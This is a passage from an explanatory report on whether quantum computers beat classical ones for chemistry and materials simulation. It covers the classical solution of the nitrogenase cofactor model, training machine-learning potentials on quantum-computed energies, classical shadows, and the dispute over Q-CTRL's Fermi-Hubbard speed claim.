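Lee and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that the model was qualitatively wrong, but still used it for their hardware layout. Four years after the laptop result, *Quantum algorithms for scientific computing* introduced the 108-qubit model and then immediately described models of the cofactor as beyond classical methods. The best-known figures from 2020 and both 2026 papers (four million, 89,000 and 6,808 physical qubits) are all for this model. They are useful for comparing quantum algorithms, but a quantum computer that ran the calculation with that many qubits would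 reproduce an answer chemists already have.

Chan's group built the 152-qubit model to include the unpaired electrons, and it became the more common benchmark. Earlier classical attempts on it were far too inaccurate. One left an estimated error of about 63 kilocalories per mole, much too large to extrapolate from.

### How the classical calculation worked

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, treated the ground state as one of many fairly simple arrangements with similar energies, rather than as a complicated mixture. The task was then to find the arrangement with the lowest energy.

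They first listed the candidate electron arrangements. The spins of three iron atoms point the opposite way to those of the other four, which gives 35 possible patterns. Three of the iron atoms also carry an extra electron, and for each pattern, 18 choices of those three atoms give the correct total spin. Each extra electron can sit in any of five orbitals, so there are 35 × 18 × 5³ = 78,750 arrangements.

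The next step was to filter them with increasingly accurate and expensive methods:

1. A mean-field calculation, in which each electron feels only the average effect of the others, started from all 78,750 arrangements. The researchers kept the 24 best solutions for each spin pattern, 840 in total.
2. Coupled-cluster theory then improved these solutions. It starts from one arrangement and adds corrections in which electrons move to other orbitals, first one or two at a time.
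3. For 12 to 24 candidates per pattern, the researchers added corrections in which three electrons move together.
4. Three finalists went on to the most expensive calculations, with four electrons moving together.

The group also used the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), which places the orbitals in a line and limits how much entanglement the description can hold between one part of the line and the rest. Raising the limit makes the result more accurate, and the calculated energy is never below the true one. Earlier DMRG calculations on this type of cluster used the same orbitals for spin-up and spin-down electrons. Zhai and colleagues let these orbitals differ, which made the results much more accurate at the same limit.

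Neither method reached chemical accuracy directly. The best DMRG energy was 8.8 kilocalories per mole above the final estimate, and the researchers extrapolated from a series of 12 smaller calculations to estimate the remainder. They could run the four-electron corrections only on parts of the model with up to 54 orbitals, so they extrapolated these as well. They estimated the corrections for five or more electrons, about 2.5 kilocalories per mole, by scaling up the result from a small molecule with two iron atoms.

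The two extrapolated energies, −22,140.4101 and −22,140.4111 hartree, differ by only 0.6 kilocalories per mole. Because the methods fail in different ways, their agreement is good evidence that both are close to the true value. But nobody has a formal theory of the extrapolations, and the group's more cautious error estimate is 1.25 kilocalories per mole, slightly worse than chemical accuracy. At least two of the arrangements have the same energy within that margin, so the calculation gives the ground-state energy but does not determine which arrangement the ground state has.

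The DMRG calculations used about 2.8 million processor-core hours, or 12 days on 10,000 cores. At the full theoretical speed of the Frontier supercomputer, they would take 46 seconds. Reaching chemical accuracy with DMRG alone, without extrapolation, would take about 23 hours at that speed, and longer in practice because real programs run slower. The group compares the 23 hours with a quantum estimate of 8.6 hours for the same model.

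Zhai and colleagues also tested whether these results hold in more realistic models, with up to 404 orbitals and with the surrounding protein in motion. The same three families of spin patterns remained lowest in energy, but one conflicts with laboratory evidence about the spin of a particular iron atom, which leaves two. At this scale they used methods that need less computation and have an uncertainty of about 5 kilocalories per mole, so nobody has yet calculated the real cofactor's energy to chemical accuracy.

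### The dispute over exponential advantage

Quantum computers can simulate how any molecule changes over time with exponentially less work than storing all its amplitudes. Finding a molecule's ground state is a different task because it also requires a good starting state. Chan points out that a quantum computer has an exponential advantage in this task only if a classical computer can easily find a good starting guess but needs exponentially more work to refine it into the full answer as molecules grow. This combination is unusual. He and his colleagues have looked for chemically relevant problems that meet both conditions and found no convincing evidence of them.

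The nitrogenase cofactor doesn't seem to need a quantum computer. Most of the classical work went into finding the right arrangement among 78,750, and a quantum computer would need the same information. If it started from a wrong arrangement, phase estimation would probably return the energy of some other state. With the right one, the overlap with states near the ground-state energy is about 0.45, so a few runs would be enough. The time taken by the classical methods used after the search grows steeply but polynomially, and the same strategy has worked on clusters with two, four and eight metal atoms. Larger enzyme cofactors are unlikely to change this, because the nitrogenase cofactor already has more transition metal atoms than any other. Garnet Chan described its ground state as "only a slightly entangled state" in the New Quantum Era interview *Quantum Chemistry's Classical Limits with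 Garnet Chan*.

Researchers who design quantum algorithms don't dispute the energy estimate, but they question how far the approach extends. Low and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, reply that the classical methods have no performance guarantee, that the best DMRG energy without extrapolation is still well above the estimate, and that the methods may not remain practical for larger molecules. The first two objections are correct. The third is unresolved, though the evidence from the smaller clusters favours Chan's view.

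The speedup could still be large without being exponential. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, the computation needed for the four-electron corrections grew roughly as the 6.6th power of the number of occupied orbitals, while the number of Toffoli gates in the best quantum algorithms grows roughly as the square of the number of orbitals. If both trends continued, doubling the size of the problem would require about 100 times as much classical computation but only four times as many Toffoli gates. That is better than a cubic speedup, and far more promising than the quadratic speedups for search and optimization. According to New Quantum Era, Google researchers have made this argument in reply to Chan, and he agrees that a polynomial or even a constant speedup would be exciting if it were large enough.

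Chan also values phase estimation because its error is known when the starting state is good, whereas the error of an extrapolation has to be estimated. A rough guess at that state is probably also easier to find than a complete classical solution. He would use a quantum computer on this problem if he had one, but sees no reason to wait for one.

In Quanta Magazine's *Key Chemistry Question Answered, No Quantum Computer Required*, James Whitfield, a quantum computing theorist at Dartmouth College, raises two further objections. He says twenty years of work on a single molecule may not transfer to others. That is a fair criticism of a method that relied on expert knowledge of iron-sulfur clusters, though preparing a quantum computer's starting state would also require some of that knowledge. He also says quantum computers were never expected to outperform classical computers at calculating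 a single ground-state energy, and that their advantage lies in simulating how a system changes over time. The theoretical case for them is stronger there, but all the resource estimates since 2016 have been for calculating a ground-state energy.

The reaction itself is still unsolved. Daniel Suess, a chemist at MIT who studies nitrogenase, told Quanta Magazine that the field is "not even close" to a full description, because the calculation covers only the resting state, before any nitrogen arrives. Reiher and colleagues noted that a complicated reaction can involve thousands of elementary steps, and each needs accurate energies. Even for the easy model, the 89,000-qubit machine could take up to a month per energy, or 80 years for a thousand. A machine with two million qubits could calculate each energy in 48 minutes, or a thousand in about a month.

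Chan's group aims to train machine learning models on accurate energies from classical calculations like these, so that the models can follow the reaction over much longer times. Quantum computers could also supply such training data, but for this cofactor they would have to outperform a classical method that already works.

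## Quantum simulations as training data for scientific AI

Simulating a chemical reaction in detail can take millions to billions of energy and force calculations, because every new arrangement of the atoms needs its own. Even an error-corrected quantum computer would be far too slow to do them all. *From sparse quantum-computing data to atomistic simulation with universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Do, Yoshida and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent simulation on quantum hardware that covered 500 time steps, or a quarter of a trillionth of a second.

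A quantum computer could instead calculate a few hard cases, and a classical AI model could learn from them to predict the rest. Tomašev and colleagues expect this route to be useful first. They note that some problems in chemistry and materials science, where AI models are already useful, are hard both to calculate classically and to measure precisely in a laboratory. The value of this approach depends on how good the classical data are, how many examples a model needs, and how quickly a quantum computer could produce them.

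### How a model learns energies and forces

A machine learning potential is a model that takes the element and position of every atom and returns the energy of the whole arrangement. It is usually a neural network that repeatedly passes information between its representations of neighbouring atoms. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the predicted energy and a reference value from a more computationally demanding calculation.

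Most training data also include forces, which are the slopes of the energy as each atom moves. A 50-atom molecule has one energy but 150 force values, three per atom, so forces make each calculation much more informative. For example, one energy can't determine both the stiffness and the resting length of a spring-like bond, but one energy and one force can. Phase estimation returns only an energy. Günther, Weymuth and colleagues note in *How to use quantum computers for biomolecular free energies* (2025) that training on energies alone takes significantly more examples.

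The reference values usually come from density functional theory (DFT), which describes a molecule by the density of its electrons instead of all their amplitudes. The theory is exact in principle, but nobody knows the formula for one of its terms, the exchange-correlation functional, so chemists use approximations, which can give qualitatively wrong answers. In *Embedded quantum computing for many-body surface reaction* (2026), a common version of DFT predicts that carbon monoxide sits in a hollow between the atoms of a copper surface, when it should sit on top of an atom.

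More data can average out random errors in the reference values but not systematic ones. If DFT makes the energy barrier of a type of reaction 3 kilocalories per mole too low, a model that reproduces DFT perfectly will have the same error, and its predicted reaction speed at room temperature will be more than a hundred times too high. A quantum computer would help if it could supply reference values without that error.

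### What classical computers already supply

Classical datasets are very large. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's collection of more than 140 million DFT calculations, which covers 83 elements and molecular systems of up to 350 atoms. The calculations took 6.6 billion processor-core hours, or about 45 each, mostly on servers that would otherwise have been idle. The models in *UMA* (2025) were trained on the first 75 million. *Zatom-2* (2026) reports that OMat24, a similar dataset for materials, has about 118 million calculations. *Open Molecular Crystals 2025 (OMC25) Dataset and Models* (2025) adds structures from over 230,000 candidate crystals.

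Levine and colleagues chose one of the most accurate functionals they could run at this scale. On a standard benchmark of 55 test sets covering chemistry without transition metals, its weighted average error is 3.2 kilocalories per mole, compared with 6.4 for B3LYP, an older and very popular functional.

Microsoft's Skala improves the functional itself by replacing the unknown term in DFT with a small neural network (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*). The network was trained on about 400,000 energy differences. Most came from coupled-cluster calculations, which correct a single electron arrangement step by step, and should be within 1 kilocalorie per mole of experiment. Skala's error on the same benchmark is 2.8 kilocalories per mole, and it needs only as much computing as simpler functionals. An earlier version was trained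 on about 150,000 examples, and accuracy has kept improving as the team has added more varied chemistry.

Skala's results also show where better data would help. On a test of the energy needed to break 200 small molecules into atoms, its average error is 0.92 kilocalories per mole for the 183 molecules that a single electron arrangement describes well. Including the other 17, which need a mixture of arrangements, raises the average to 1.23, which implies an error of about 4.6 on those 17. Luise and colleagues had no training data for such molecules. But the test's reference values came from a more computationally demanding classical method, so a quantum computer isn't necessary for molecules this small. To be useful, it would have to supply data for larger molecules of this kind.

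Generating data classically can take a great deal of computing time for molecules like the nitrogenase cofactor. The most demanding part of the classical calculation for that cofactor took 2.8 million core hours, about 60,000 times as much as a typical OMol25 calculation. The entire OMol25 computing budget would cover only about 2,400 calculations of that size.

### How data can make a hard problem learnable

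A quantum computer would not have to solve every hard case, because examples can make a hard problem easier. Suppose a list of p numbers sets the amplitudes at the start of a quantum circuit, and the output is the average result of a measurement at the end. However large the circuit is, the output is always a quadratic formula in the p numbers. For p = 2 it is

output = a × x₁² + b × x₁x₂ + c × x₂²

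A classical computer may be unable to work out a, b and c from the circuit. But if a quantum computer supplies the output for three suitable inputs, a classical computer can solve for the coefficients and then predict the output for any other input. With p = 1,000 there are about 500,000 coefficients, so the method needs about that many examples.

In 2021, Hsin-Yuan Huang, Michael Broughton and others showed that classical algorithms with access to data can solve problems that classical algorithms without data can't. Some problems seem to remain hard even with data. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of factoring, where researchers believe that examples of factored numbers would not help a classical computer factor new ones.

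Huang, Kueng and colleagues (2021), in *Provably efficient machine learning for quantum many-body problems*, applied the idea to ground states. They considered a material whose behaviour depends on m adjustable parameters, such as the strength of the interactions between its particles. A classical model sees measurements of the ground state at randomly chosen settings and then predicts its properties at new ones. They proved that this works under four conditions:

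1. Each particle interacts only with others nearby.
2. The energy formula changes smoothly with the parameters.
3. The ground state stays separated from the next energy level by at least a fixed gap.
4. The property is a sum of terms that each involve only a few particles.

The number of training examples is then m raised to a power proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error. If the unknown constant in the exponent is one, ten parameters require 10,000 examples for an ε of 0.25 and 10 billion for an ε of 0.1. Huang and colleagues proved that no method can do much better without further assumptions. They also proved that a classical algorithm without data can't offer the same guarantee, unless classical computers can efficiently solve a large class of problems widely believed to be intractable. This second result doesn't show that quantum computers could produce the data, since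 some ground states are probably hard for them too. The paper gives a contrived example, based on factoring, in which they could.

In tests, the method needed far fewer examples than the theory requires. For a chain of 51 atoms with two adjustable parameters, 20 training points were enough for good predictions. For a grid of magnetic particles with random interaction strengths, 90 training points were enough to predict most correlations between particles about as well as measuring the true ground state 500 times. Both tests used data from classical calculations, which were accurate for these systems. *Exponentially improved efficient machine learning for quantum many-body states with provable guarantees* (2023) later reduced the number of examples the theory requires and dropped the requirement for a gap, though for a limited number of parameters.

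The original theorem doesn't fit molecules well. Electrons repel each other at any distance, and the hardest molecules often have several states with almost the same energy, as the nitrogenase cofactor does. The guarantee also applies to the average error at a fixed tolerance, while chemists need to know tiny differences between large energies. The theorem therefore shows that the approach can work, but not how many quantum calculations a useful model of chemistry would need.

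### Classical shadows

A model needs a compact record of a quantum state to learn from it. Writing down every amplitude of a 51-qubit state would take about 2 × 10^15 numbers. *Predicting Many Properties of a Quantum System from Very Few Measurements* (2020) introduced a much shorter record, called a classical shadow.

The machine prepares the state and measures each qubit in one of three ways, called X, Y and Z, chosen at random. Z is the ordinary measurement, X applies a Hadamard gate first, and Y applies a slightly different gate first. The choice and the result for each qubit fit in three bits. The machine then repeats both steps. For 51 qubits and 500 repetitions, the record takes up less than 10 kilobytes.

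A classical computer estimates how often two particular qubits agree under a Z measurement by using only the runs in which both happened to get Z, which is one run in nine, or about 56 of the 500. The same 500 runs can be reused for every pair of qubits, so the number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of qubits. But a property that involves ten qubits can use only one run in 59,049, so shadows are suited to properties that involve only a few qubits.

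Each run also uses up a copy of the state. If preparing each copy of a molecule's ground state took a full run of phase estimation, 500 copies would take about 17 days at 48 minutes per run, or more than 40 years at a month per run. Phase estimation gives a state's energy directly, so shadows are for its other properties, such as magnetic order.

### How many energies a quantum computer could supply

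The smallest surface-code design for the nitrogenase cofactor takes up to a month to calculate one energy. At a month per energy, one machine would produce 12 a year, so a dataset of 10,000 would take over 800 machine-years. Datasets can be this large even for a narrow problem. Günther and colleagues refined a model of one drug binding to one protein with 4,570 accurate energies for the drug and protein together and 5,441 for the drug in water. They calculated all of them on classical computers.

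The table shows how the total depends on the machine and the molecule. The first four rows use the previous section's estimates for the easy 108-qubit cofactor model. The last two rows are for a 60-orbital model of the drug. All rows assume one run per energy.

| Machine and molecule | Time per energy | Energies per year | Time for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cofactor, 89,000 physical qubits | 1 month | 12 | 830 years |
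| Cofactor, 6,808 cat qubits | 1 day | 365 | 27 years |
| Cofactor, 1.1 million physical qubits | 1.1 hours | 8,000 | 15 months |
| Cofactor, 2 million physical qubits | 48 minutes | 11,000 | 11 months |
| Drug, 10 microseconds per gate | 33 hours | 260 | 38 years |
| Drug, 0.1 microseconds per gate | 20 minutes | 26,000 | 5 months |

Larger machines produce many more energies per qubit. Two million physical qubits could form 22 machines of the 89,000-qubit design, which would together produce about 270 energies a year, while a single two-million-qubit machine would produce 11,000. The harder 152-qubit model of the cofactor needs about three times as many hard operations, so the large machine would produce perhaps 3,700 energies a year for it, more than the 2,400 that the whole OMol25 budget would produce. A quantum computer of this size could therefore be a better source of data for molecules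 as hard as the cofactor, provided that someone has already found a good starting state for each arrangement of the atoms and that no classical method needing less computation is accurate enough.

If the trends in the previous section hold, smaller molecules help classical computers more than quantum ones. Halving the size of the problem would make each quantum calculation about four times faster, but would cut the computing needed for the most demanding classical corrections by a factor of about 100. Günther and colleagues judged in 2025 that a quantum computer would need to handle more than 30 orbitals to outperform the best classical methods, and used 60 for their estimate. Zhai and colleagues have since solved a 76-orbital problem classically, although that took a great deal of computing and expert knowledge.

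The 20-minute figure for the drug assumes about 1,000 logical qubits and a gate time of 0.1 microseconds, a hundred times shorter than the usual 10 microseconds per hard operation. Günther and colleagues expect better algorithms to cut the number of operations by a factor of 10 to 100, which would make up for some or all of the difference. However, they say the model needs energies accurate to about 1 kilojoule per mole, and their operation count allows an error about four times larger. Meeting that target with phase estimation would take about four times as long.

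Active learning reduces the number of reference calculations needed to train a model. The model estimates how uncertain it is about each new structure, and reference values are calculated only for the most uncertain ones. Günther and colleagues used this to train a first model on DFT data, starting from 2,000 points. They then used transfer learning, in which a model trained on plentiful, easily computed data is adjusted with a smaller amount of accurate data. This took 10,000 accurate energies, fewer than training from scratch would have needed.

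Active learning chooses each new point based on previous results, which limits how many quantum computers can work at once. Without that limit, 56 machines taking 20 minutes per energy could finish 4,000 energies in a day. Günther and colleagues think a calculation would have to finish within a day to compete with laboratory experiments.

A general-purpose model needs much more data. At 11,000 energies a year, one machine would take about 36 years to match Skala's 400,000 training examples. Quantum data are more likely to be useful for correcting an existing model on a few difficult systems than for replacing its original training data.

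### Models trained on quantum-computed data

Several teams have already trained models on data from real quantum hardware. In *Machine learning on quantum experimental data toward solving quantum many-body problems*, Cho and Kim (2023) used a 127-qubit IBM machine to prepare the ground states of 200 versions of a 12-site chain along which particles can hop. They trained a model on the resulting data to predict the correlations between sites, and its typical error on 10,000 new versions was 0.017. They had first used several techniques to reduce the effect of hardware errors on the training data, which had a typical error of 0.024 without those techniques. A classical computer calculated the exact answers for the test, and particles that only hop are easy to simulate classically at any system size. Cho and Kim also trained a model on shadows from the hardware to sort 44-qubit states into two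 phases of matter, and it made one mistake in 40 test cases.

*ShadowGPT* (2024) trained a larger model on classical shadows, but a classical computer simulated the quantum device that was supposed to produce them.

Do and colleagues report that earlier attempts to train chemistry models on quantum data involved systems of only a few atoms, and that the data were too noisy and incomplete to improve the models. In their own experiment, from September 2026, they started with a large model trained on DFT data for molecules and crystals, and adjusted it using just 26 energies calculated with the help of a 144-qubit superconducting quantum computer at the University of Osaka. While adjusting the model, they also kept training it on a random 0.1% of its original data so that it would not forget what it had learned.

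The 26 energies covered three systems, and the results were mixed:

- **A reaction inside a carbon nanotube (3 energies).** The error in the energy barrier fell from 15.4 to 4.8 kilocalories per mole, but the error in the energy of the products rose from 7.3 to 12.2. The three energies were for the reaction outside the nanotube.
- **Water sticking to a porous material (14 energies).** The model's value for the heat released changed from 28.8 to 47.3 kilojoules per mole, compared with a reference value of 48.0.
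- **Carbon monoxide on a metal alloy particle (9 energies).** The original model preferred the wrong site, a bridge between two iridium atoms. The adjusted model preferred the top of one atom, in agreement with other studies of iridium.

The experiment shows that a few accurate energies can correct a large model in specific cases, but not that the quantum computer was necessary. Do, Yoshida and colleagues (2026) describe how they obtained the energies in *Quantum computing for accurate large-scale electronic-structure calculations*. For each structure, the quantum computer ran a circuit 10,000 times to find the most important arrangements of a few electrons, and a classical computer then found the best mixture of those arrangements. Classical coupled-cluster theory accounted for the other nearby electrons, and DFT described the surroundings of the water molecule and the carbon monoxide.

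The quantum part used at most four electrons in four orbitals, which have only 36 possible arrangements with equal numbers of up and down spins. The water calculation used two electrons in two orbitals, which have four such arrangements. A laptop can solve either problem exactly in a fraction of a second. The researchers also chose the circuits' settings by simulating them on a classical computer. Most of the improvement over DFT must therefore come from the classical steps. For carbon monoxide, plain DFT already preferred the correct site, so the adjustment fixed an error that the large model had made.

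Do and colleagues did not adjust a second copy of the model with purely classical energies for the same 26 structures, so their results can't show whether quantum data are better. They also trained on all 26 energies, leaving none for testing. The review *Quantum Deep Learning* (2026) argues that comparisons in this field mean most when the competing methods have the same data budget and accuracy target, and finds that nobody has yet established a quantum advantage in large-scale, chemically accurate calculations. A convincing test would need molecules for which the best classical energies are wrong by more than chemical accuracy, and laboratory measurements to show which model is right.

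## The Fermi-Hubbard model and the search for new materials

The theoretical case for quantum computers is strongest for simulating how quantum systems change over time. Researchers often test this on the Fermi-Hubbard model, a simplified picture of electrons in a solid. In May 2026 the company Q-CTRL announced that an IBM quantum processor had simulated the model about 3,000 times faster than standard classical software. By August, researchers had used a single AI chip to calculate every quantity from the experiment in under an hour. The model could still help explain some superconductors, but even a correct simulation is many steps away from better AI hardware.

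### Electrons on a grid

The model places electrons on a grid of sites, which stand for the atoms of a solid. Each site can be empty, hold one electron with spin up or spin down, or hold one of each. Electrons hop between neighbouring sites with a strength t, and two electrons on the same site add an energy U:

energy = −t × (hopping between neighbours) + U × (number of doubly occupied sites)

The smallest interesting case has two sites and two electrons with opposite spins. Its lowest energy is (U − √(U² + 16t²))/2. With no repulsion (U = 0), this is −2t, and the electrons share a site half the time. With U = 8t, they share a site only about 5% of the time. Avoiding each other restricts their hopping, so the lowest energy rises to −0.47t. A chain of 60 sites has 4^60, or about 10^36, possible arrangements of electrons. A quantum computer needs two qubits per site, just as it needs two per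 orbital for the cofactor.

Physicists care about the model mainly because of the cuprates, copper-oxide materials that conduct electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier superconductors. Researchers discovered them in 1986 and still disagree about how they work. The electrons responsible for the superconductivity move in flat layers, and many physicists think the model on a two-dimensional grid captures their essential behavior. A reliable solution could show whether repulsion between electrons is enough to cause superconductivity, and what would strengthen it. The US energy department has made the model a target for quantum computers.

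### Why change over time is hard to simulate

Classical methods can handle many ground states because the particles in them are only modestly entangled. A tensor network stores such a state as a set of small tables, one per site, each linked to its neighbours. The size of the links, called the bond dimension, limits how much entanglement the tables can describe. For a chain of sites, computing time grows as the cube of the bond dimension.

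In a quench, the system starts in a simple state that is not its ground state and then evolves freely. Entanglement grows steadily with time, so the bond dimension needed grows exponentially. If it doubled with each unit of time, the computing needed for each step would grow eightfold per unit, and a billionfold over ten units. A quantum computer's steps take the same time however entangled the state becomes. Because the starting state is easy to prepare, a quantum computer also avoids the search for a good starting guess that ground-state calculations need.

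Simulating time evolution is still difficult with neural networks. In *Neural quantum states in condensed matter*, Rigo, Wurst and colleagues (2026) rank it among the hardest problems in many-particle physics and note that the methods for it work only with fairly small networks.

### Q-CTRL's experiment

*Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models* (Hartnett, Najafi and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of a 60-site chain on 120 of the 156 qubits in an IBM Heron processor. The researchers work at Q-CTRL, which makes software that reduces errors on quantum hardware. They started with one electron per site and alternating spins, and followed the electrons for six time units, each roughly the time an electron takes to hop between sites. With a hopping strength typical of cuprates, about 0.4 electronvolts, six units last about 10 millionths of a billionth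 of a second. The researchers set U to −2t, so the electrons attracted each other, unlike those in the cuprate model.

The circuit alternates between applying the hopping and the interaction for short times, an approximation called Trotterization. It used 30 steps of 0.2 time units each, and every second step mirrored the one before to cancel some of the approximation error. The largest circuit had 9,057 two-qubit gates in 152 layers. For each time point, the team ran a circuit 20,000 times and recorded where the electrons were. These records give 7,260 quantities: the average occupation of each site by each spin, and the correlation between every pair of these occupations.

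The processor did not correct errors. At one error per 1,000 gates, each run of the largest circuit would contain about nine, though an error in one part of the chain takes time to affect distant sites. Hartnett and colleagues reduced errors in several ways:

- They arranged the electrons on the chip so that the circuit needed fewer gates, and avoided the worst qubits.
- They used control pulses that cancel some of the noise on idle qubits.
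- They ran randomly varied but equivalent versions of each circuit, so that systematic errors partly averaged out.
- They corrected the results for misread qubits and for qubits that had decayed to 0.

None of this requires the exponentially growing number of extra runs that some other error-reduction methods need.

In a second experiment, the team removed one electron from the middle of a 31-site chain. The missing charge and the disturbance in the spins spread at different speeds, as theory predicts. This experiment used a deeper circuit, with more than 13,800 two-qubit gates in 452 layers.

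The speed claim concerns the 60-site chain. The quantum processor's runs took 2 minutes 46 seconds, or about 4 minutes 25 seconds with the extra runs used to correct the results. The classical baseline was the time-dependent variational principle (TDVP), a tensor-network method that evolves the whole state. The ITensor package took more than 160 hours to run it at a bond dimension of 4,096 on a server with 32 virtual processor cores. A second package, TeNPy, took about 23 hours on the same server, which reduces the speedup from over 3,000 to about 500. The revised paper gives both figures.

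The quantum and classical results agreed to within about 1% until time 5.2. By time 6 they differed by about 4%, and Hartnett and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell which was right.

Q-CTRL (2026) called the result the first practical quantum advantage, which it defined as beating the best available conventional method on a problem of known commercial or scientific relevance. It limited the claim to the tools available at the time and acknowledged that better classical software might appear.

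### The classical replies

The first challenge came within a week. According to PostQuantum's *Q-CTRL Achieves Practical Quantum Advantage* (2026), the company Algorithmiq reproduced the data for one site in 2 minutes 30 seconds on a laptop. Its method, Majorana propagation, works backwards through the circuit from a single measured quantity. Q-CTRL replied that the quantum processor had produced thousands of quantities at once. At Algorithmiq's speed, a laptop would need about 300 hours to compute all 7,260.

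In June, Rausch, Singh and colleagues (2026) at Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company, published a stronger reply, *Pushing the Classical Frontier of 1D Fermi–Hubbard Quench Dynamics*. They also used TDVP, but ran it on Nvidia H200 chips and used a symmetry between empty and doubly occupied sites to store fewer numbers. They reached a bond dimension of 62,000, which gave reliable results to time 7, beyond the end of the quantum experiment. Their results confirmed that the quantum data was accurate through time 6.

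Rausch and colleagues reported reducing the quantum speedup to a factor of 36, but this figure comes from a run with a bond dimension of about 4,900, which becomes inaccurate before time 6. Their run with a bond dimension of 30,000, which is reliable for the whole experiment, took 89 times as long as the quantum processor.

In August a group at Caltech removed most of the remaining gap (Ouyang, Chi and Chan, 2026, *Fast classical simulation of 'Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models'*). Garnet Chan also led the classical calculation of the nitrogenase cofactor. TDVP works forward in time and has to describe the whole chain at every step. Ouyang and colleagues instead worked inwards from both ends, keeping a compressed record of how the rest of the chain affects a given site over the whole period. A bond dimension of 32 was enough to match the quantum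 processor's accuracy, and they could reuse the same records to calculate many quantities.

| Calculation | Hardware | Time | Multiple of the quantum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum processor | 120 qubits | 2 min 46 s | 1 |
| Hartnett and colleagues, ITensor | 32 virtual cores | over 160 hours | over 3,400 |
| Hartnett and colleagues, TeNPy | 32 virtual cores | about 23 hours | 500 |
| Rausch and colleagues, bond dimension 4,900 | 1 AI chip | 1 h 40 min | 36 |
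| Rausch and colleagues, bond dimension 30,000 | 1 AI chip | 4 h 6 min | 89 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 1 AI chip | 54 min | 20 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | up to 120 AI chips | 161 s (estimated) | 1 |

The last row would cost about $30 at cloud prices, and the row above it about $5. The 161 seconds is an estimate based on the longest job, and it is probably close because the jobs are independent.

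The quantum processor's records also contain correlations among three or more electrons. The Caltech method doesn't produce these, and computing them classically would take extra work. But nobody in this dispute has identified a scientific question that depends on them. The choice of problem also favoured classical computers, because tensor networks work best on chains.

### Checking a result that no classical computer can reproduce

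Hartnett and colleagues could check their results only up to time 5.2, because their classical baseline was unreliable after that. The speedup grows with the simulated time, so it was largest where they had the least evidence that the quantum answer was right. Rausch and colleagues checked the results for times 5.2 to 6, but their check also showed that a classical computer could produce the same data. Hartnett and colleagues correctly welcomed this as independent confirmation that their hardware was accurate.

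Some other quantum calculations are easier to check. Anyone can check a factoring result by multiplying the factors. Many ground-state methods can only overestimate the energy, so the lowest result is the best. Time evolution has no comparable test. Agreement can also be misleading late in a quench, because the average occupations in Q-CTRL's experiment settled towards one half, which a chip returning random bits would also give.

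Researchers have tried three substitutes for a classical check. The first is to test the machine on a case with a known answer. *Fermionic dynamics on a trapped-ion quantum computer beyond exact classical simulation* (2025) compared a 56-qubit experiment with exact results for non-interacting electrons and found the experiment more accurate than TDVP. That is encouraging, but the machine could still make larger errors when the electrons interact.

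Another check is to change the noise deliberately. IBM (2026) and Algorithmiq simulated an irregular quantum material for which the leading classical methods gave conflicting answers. They added noise, altered the gate settings and used several processors, and the results remained stable. An error common to all the runs could still go unnoticed.

The third approach is to detect errors during the calculation. SciTechDaily's *Quantum Computer Solves a Problem in 15 Minutes* describes how IBM and the University of Chicago ran a circuit on 70 logical qubits that let them calculate a minimum accuracy for the output. This is the most convincing of the three, but the task was to generate random-looking bit strings, and the circuit had only 468 hard operations, while the 2025 circuit for the easy model of the nitrogenase cofactor needs 340 million.

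Claims of quantum advantage in simulation have also failed before. In March 2025 a group reported in Science that a quantum computer had simulated hundreds of interacting qubits, which they said classical computers could not do. Physicists at the Flatiron Institute later reproduced the behaviour with tensor networks and ran many of the first calculations on a laptop, according to SciTechDaily's *Physicists Solve a “Quantum-Only” Problem Using an Ordinary Laptop*.

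### Neural networks and the two-dimensional model

Quantum computers have a better chance on two-dimensional grids, where tensor networks are much less efficient. But the three two-dimensional experiments that Hartnett and colleagues list covered only 28 to 36 sites and reached time 2 at most. Classical methods are improving there too. *Majorana string simulation of nonequilibrium dynamics in two-dimensional lattice fermion systems* (2025) simulated a 7 × 7 grid and found good qualitative agreement with an earlier experiment.

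Some of the best results for ground states in two dimensions now come from neural networks. A neural quantum state is a network that takes an arrangement of electrons and returns its amplitude. It learns without example data. The computer samples arrangements with probabilities given by the squared amplitudes, estimates the average energy, and adjusts the network's weights to lower it. Swapping two identical electrons must also flip the sign of the amplitude. Designers usually ensure this by feeding the network's output into a determinant, a formula with the same property.

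Researchers usually study the case where U = 8t and an eighth of the electrons are missing, as in many cuprates. If electrons hop only between nearest neighbours, most methods give stripes but no superconductivity. In these stripes, the missing electrons gather in lines between bands of alternating spins. Adding a weaker diagonal hop makes the model more realistic, but the results conflict. *Solving the Hubbard model with Neural Quantum States* (2025) reports stripes without superconductivity, while *Superconductivity in the two-dimensional Hubbard model revealed by neural quantum states* (2025) reports both together.

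The most accurate calculation so far shows why they disagree. In *Extreme competition between stripes and superconductivity in the hole-doped Hubbard model*, Chen, Gray and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of network on grids of up to 32 × 32 sites, using up to 1,024 GPUs, and reached lower energies than any earlier study. Without the diagonal hop, one kind of network produced a striped state and the other two produced a superconducting state. The superconducting state was lower in energy by 0.0003t per site on a 16 × 16 grid, but the striped state was lower by 0.0006t on the 32 × 32 grid. With the diagonal hop, the best state has strong stripes and little or no superconductivity, but a strongly superconducting state is only about 0.001t per site higher in energy. At a hopping strength of 0.4 electronvolts, that difference is about 0.01 kilocalories per mole per site, a hundredth of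 chemical accuracy.

Chen and colleagues conclude that training does not remove the biases that come from a neural network's design, so researchers should compare several designs. Phase estimation on a quantum computer would not have this bias. The required precision is not extreme, because an energy difference of 0.0006t per site adds up to about 0.6t over 1,024 sites. But phase estimation would need a good starting guess for each competing state, and these guesses get harder to find as the grid grows.

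AI also helps with classical simulation in a more ordinary way. Chen and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to write parts of the simulation code and submit and monitor some of the computations.

### From a simulation to better AI hardware

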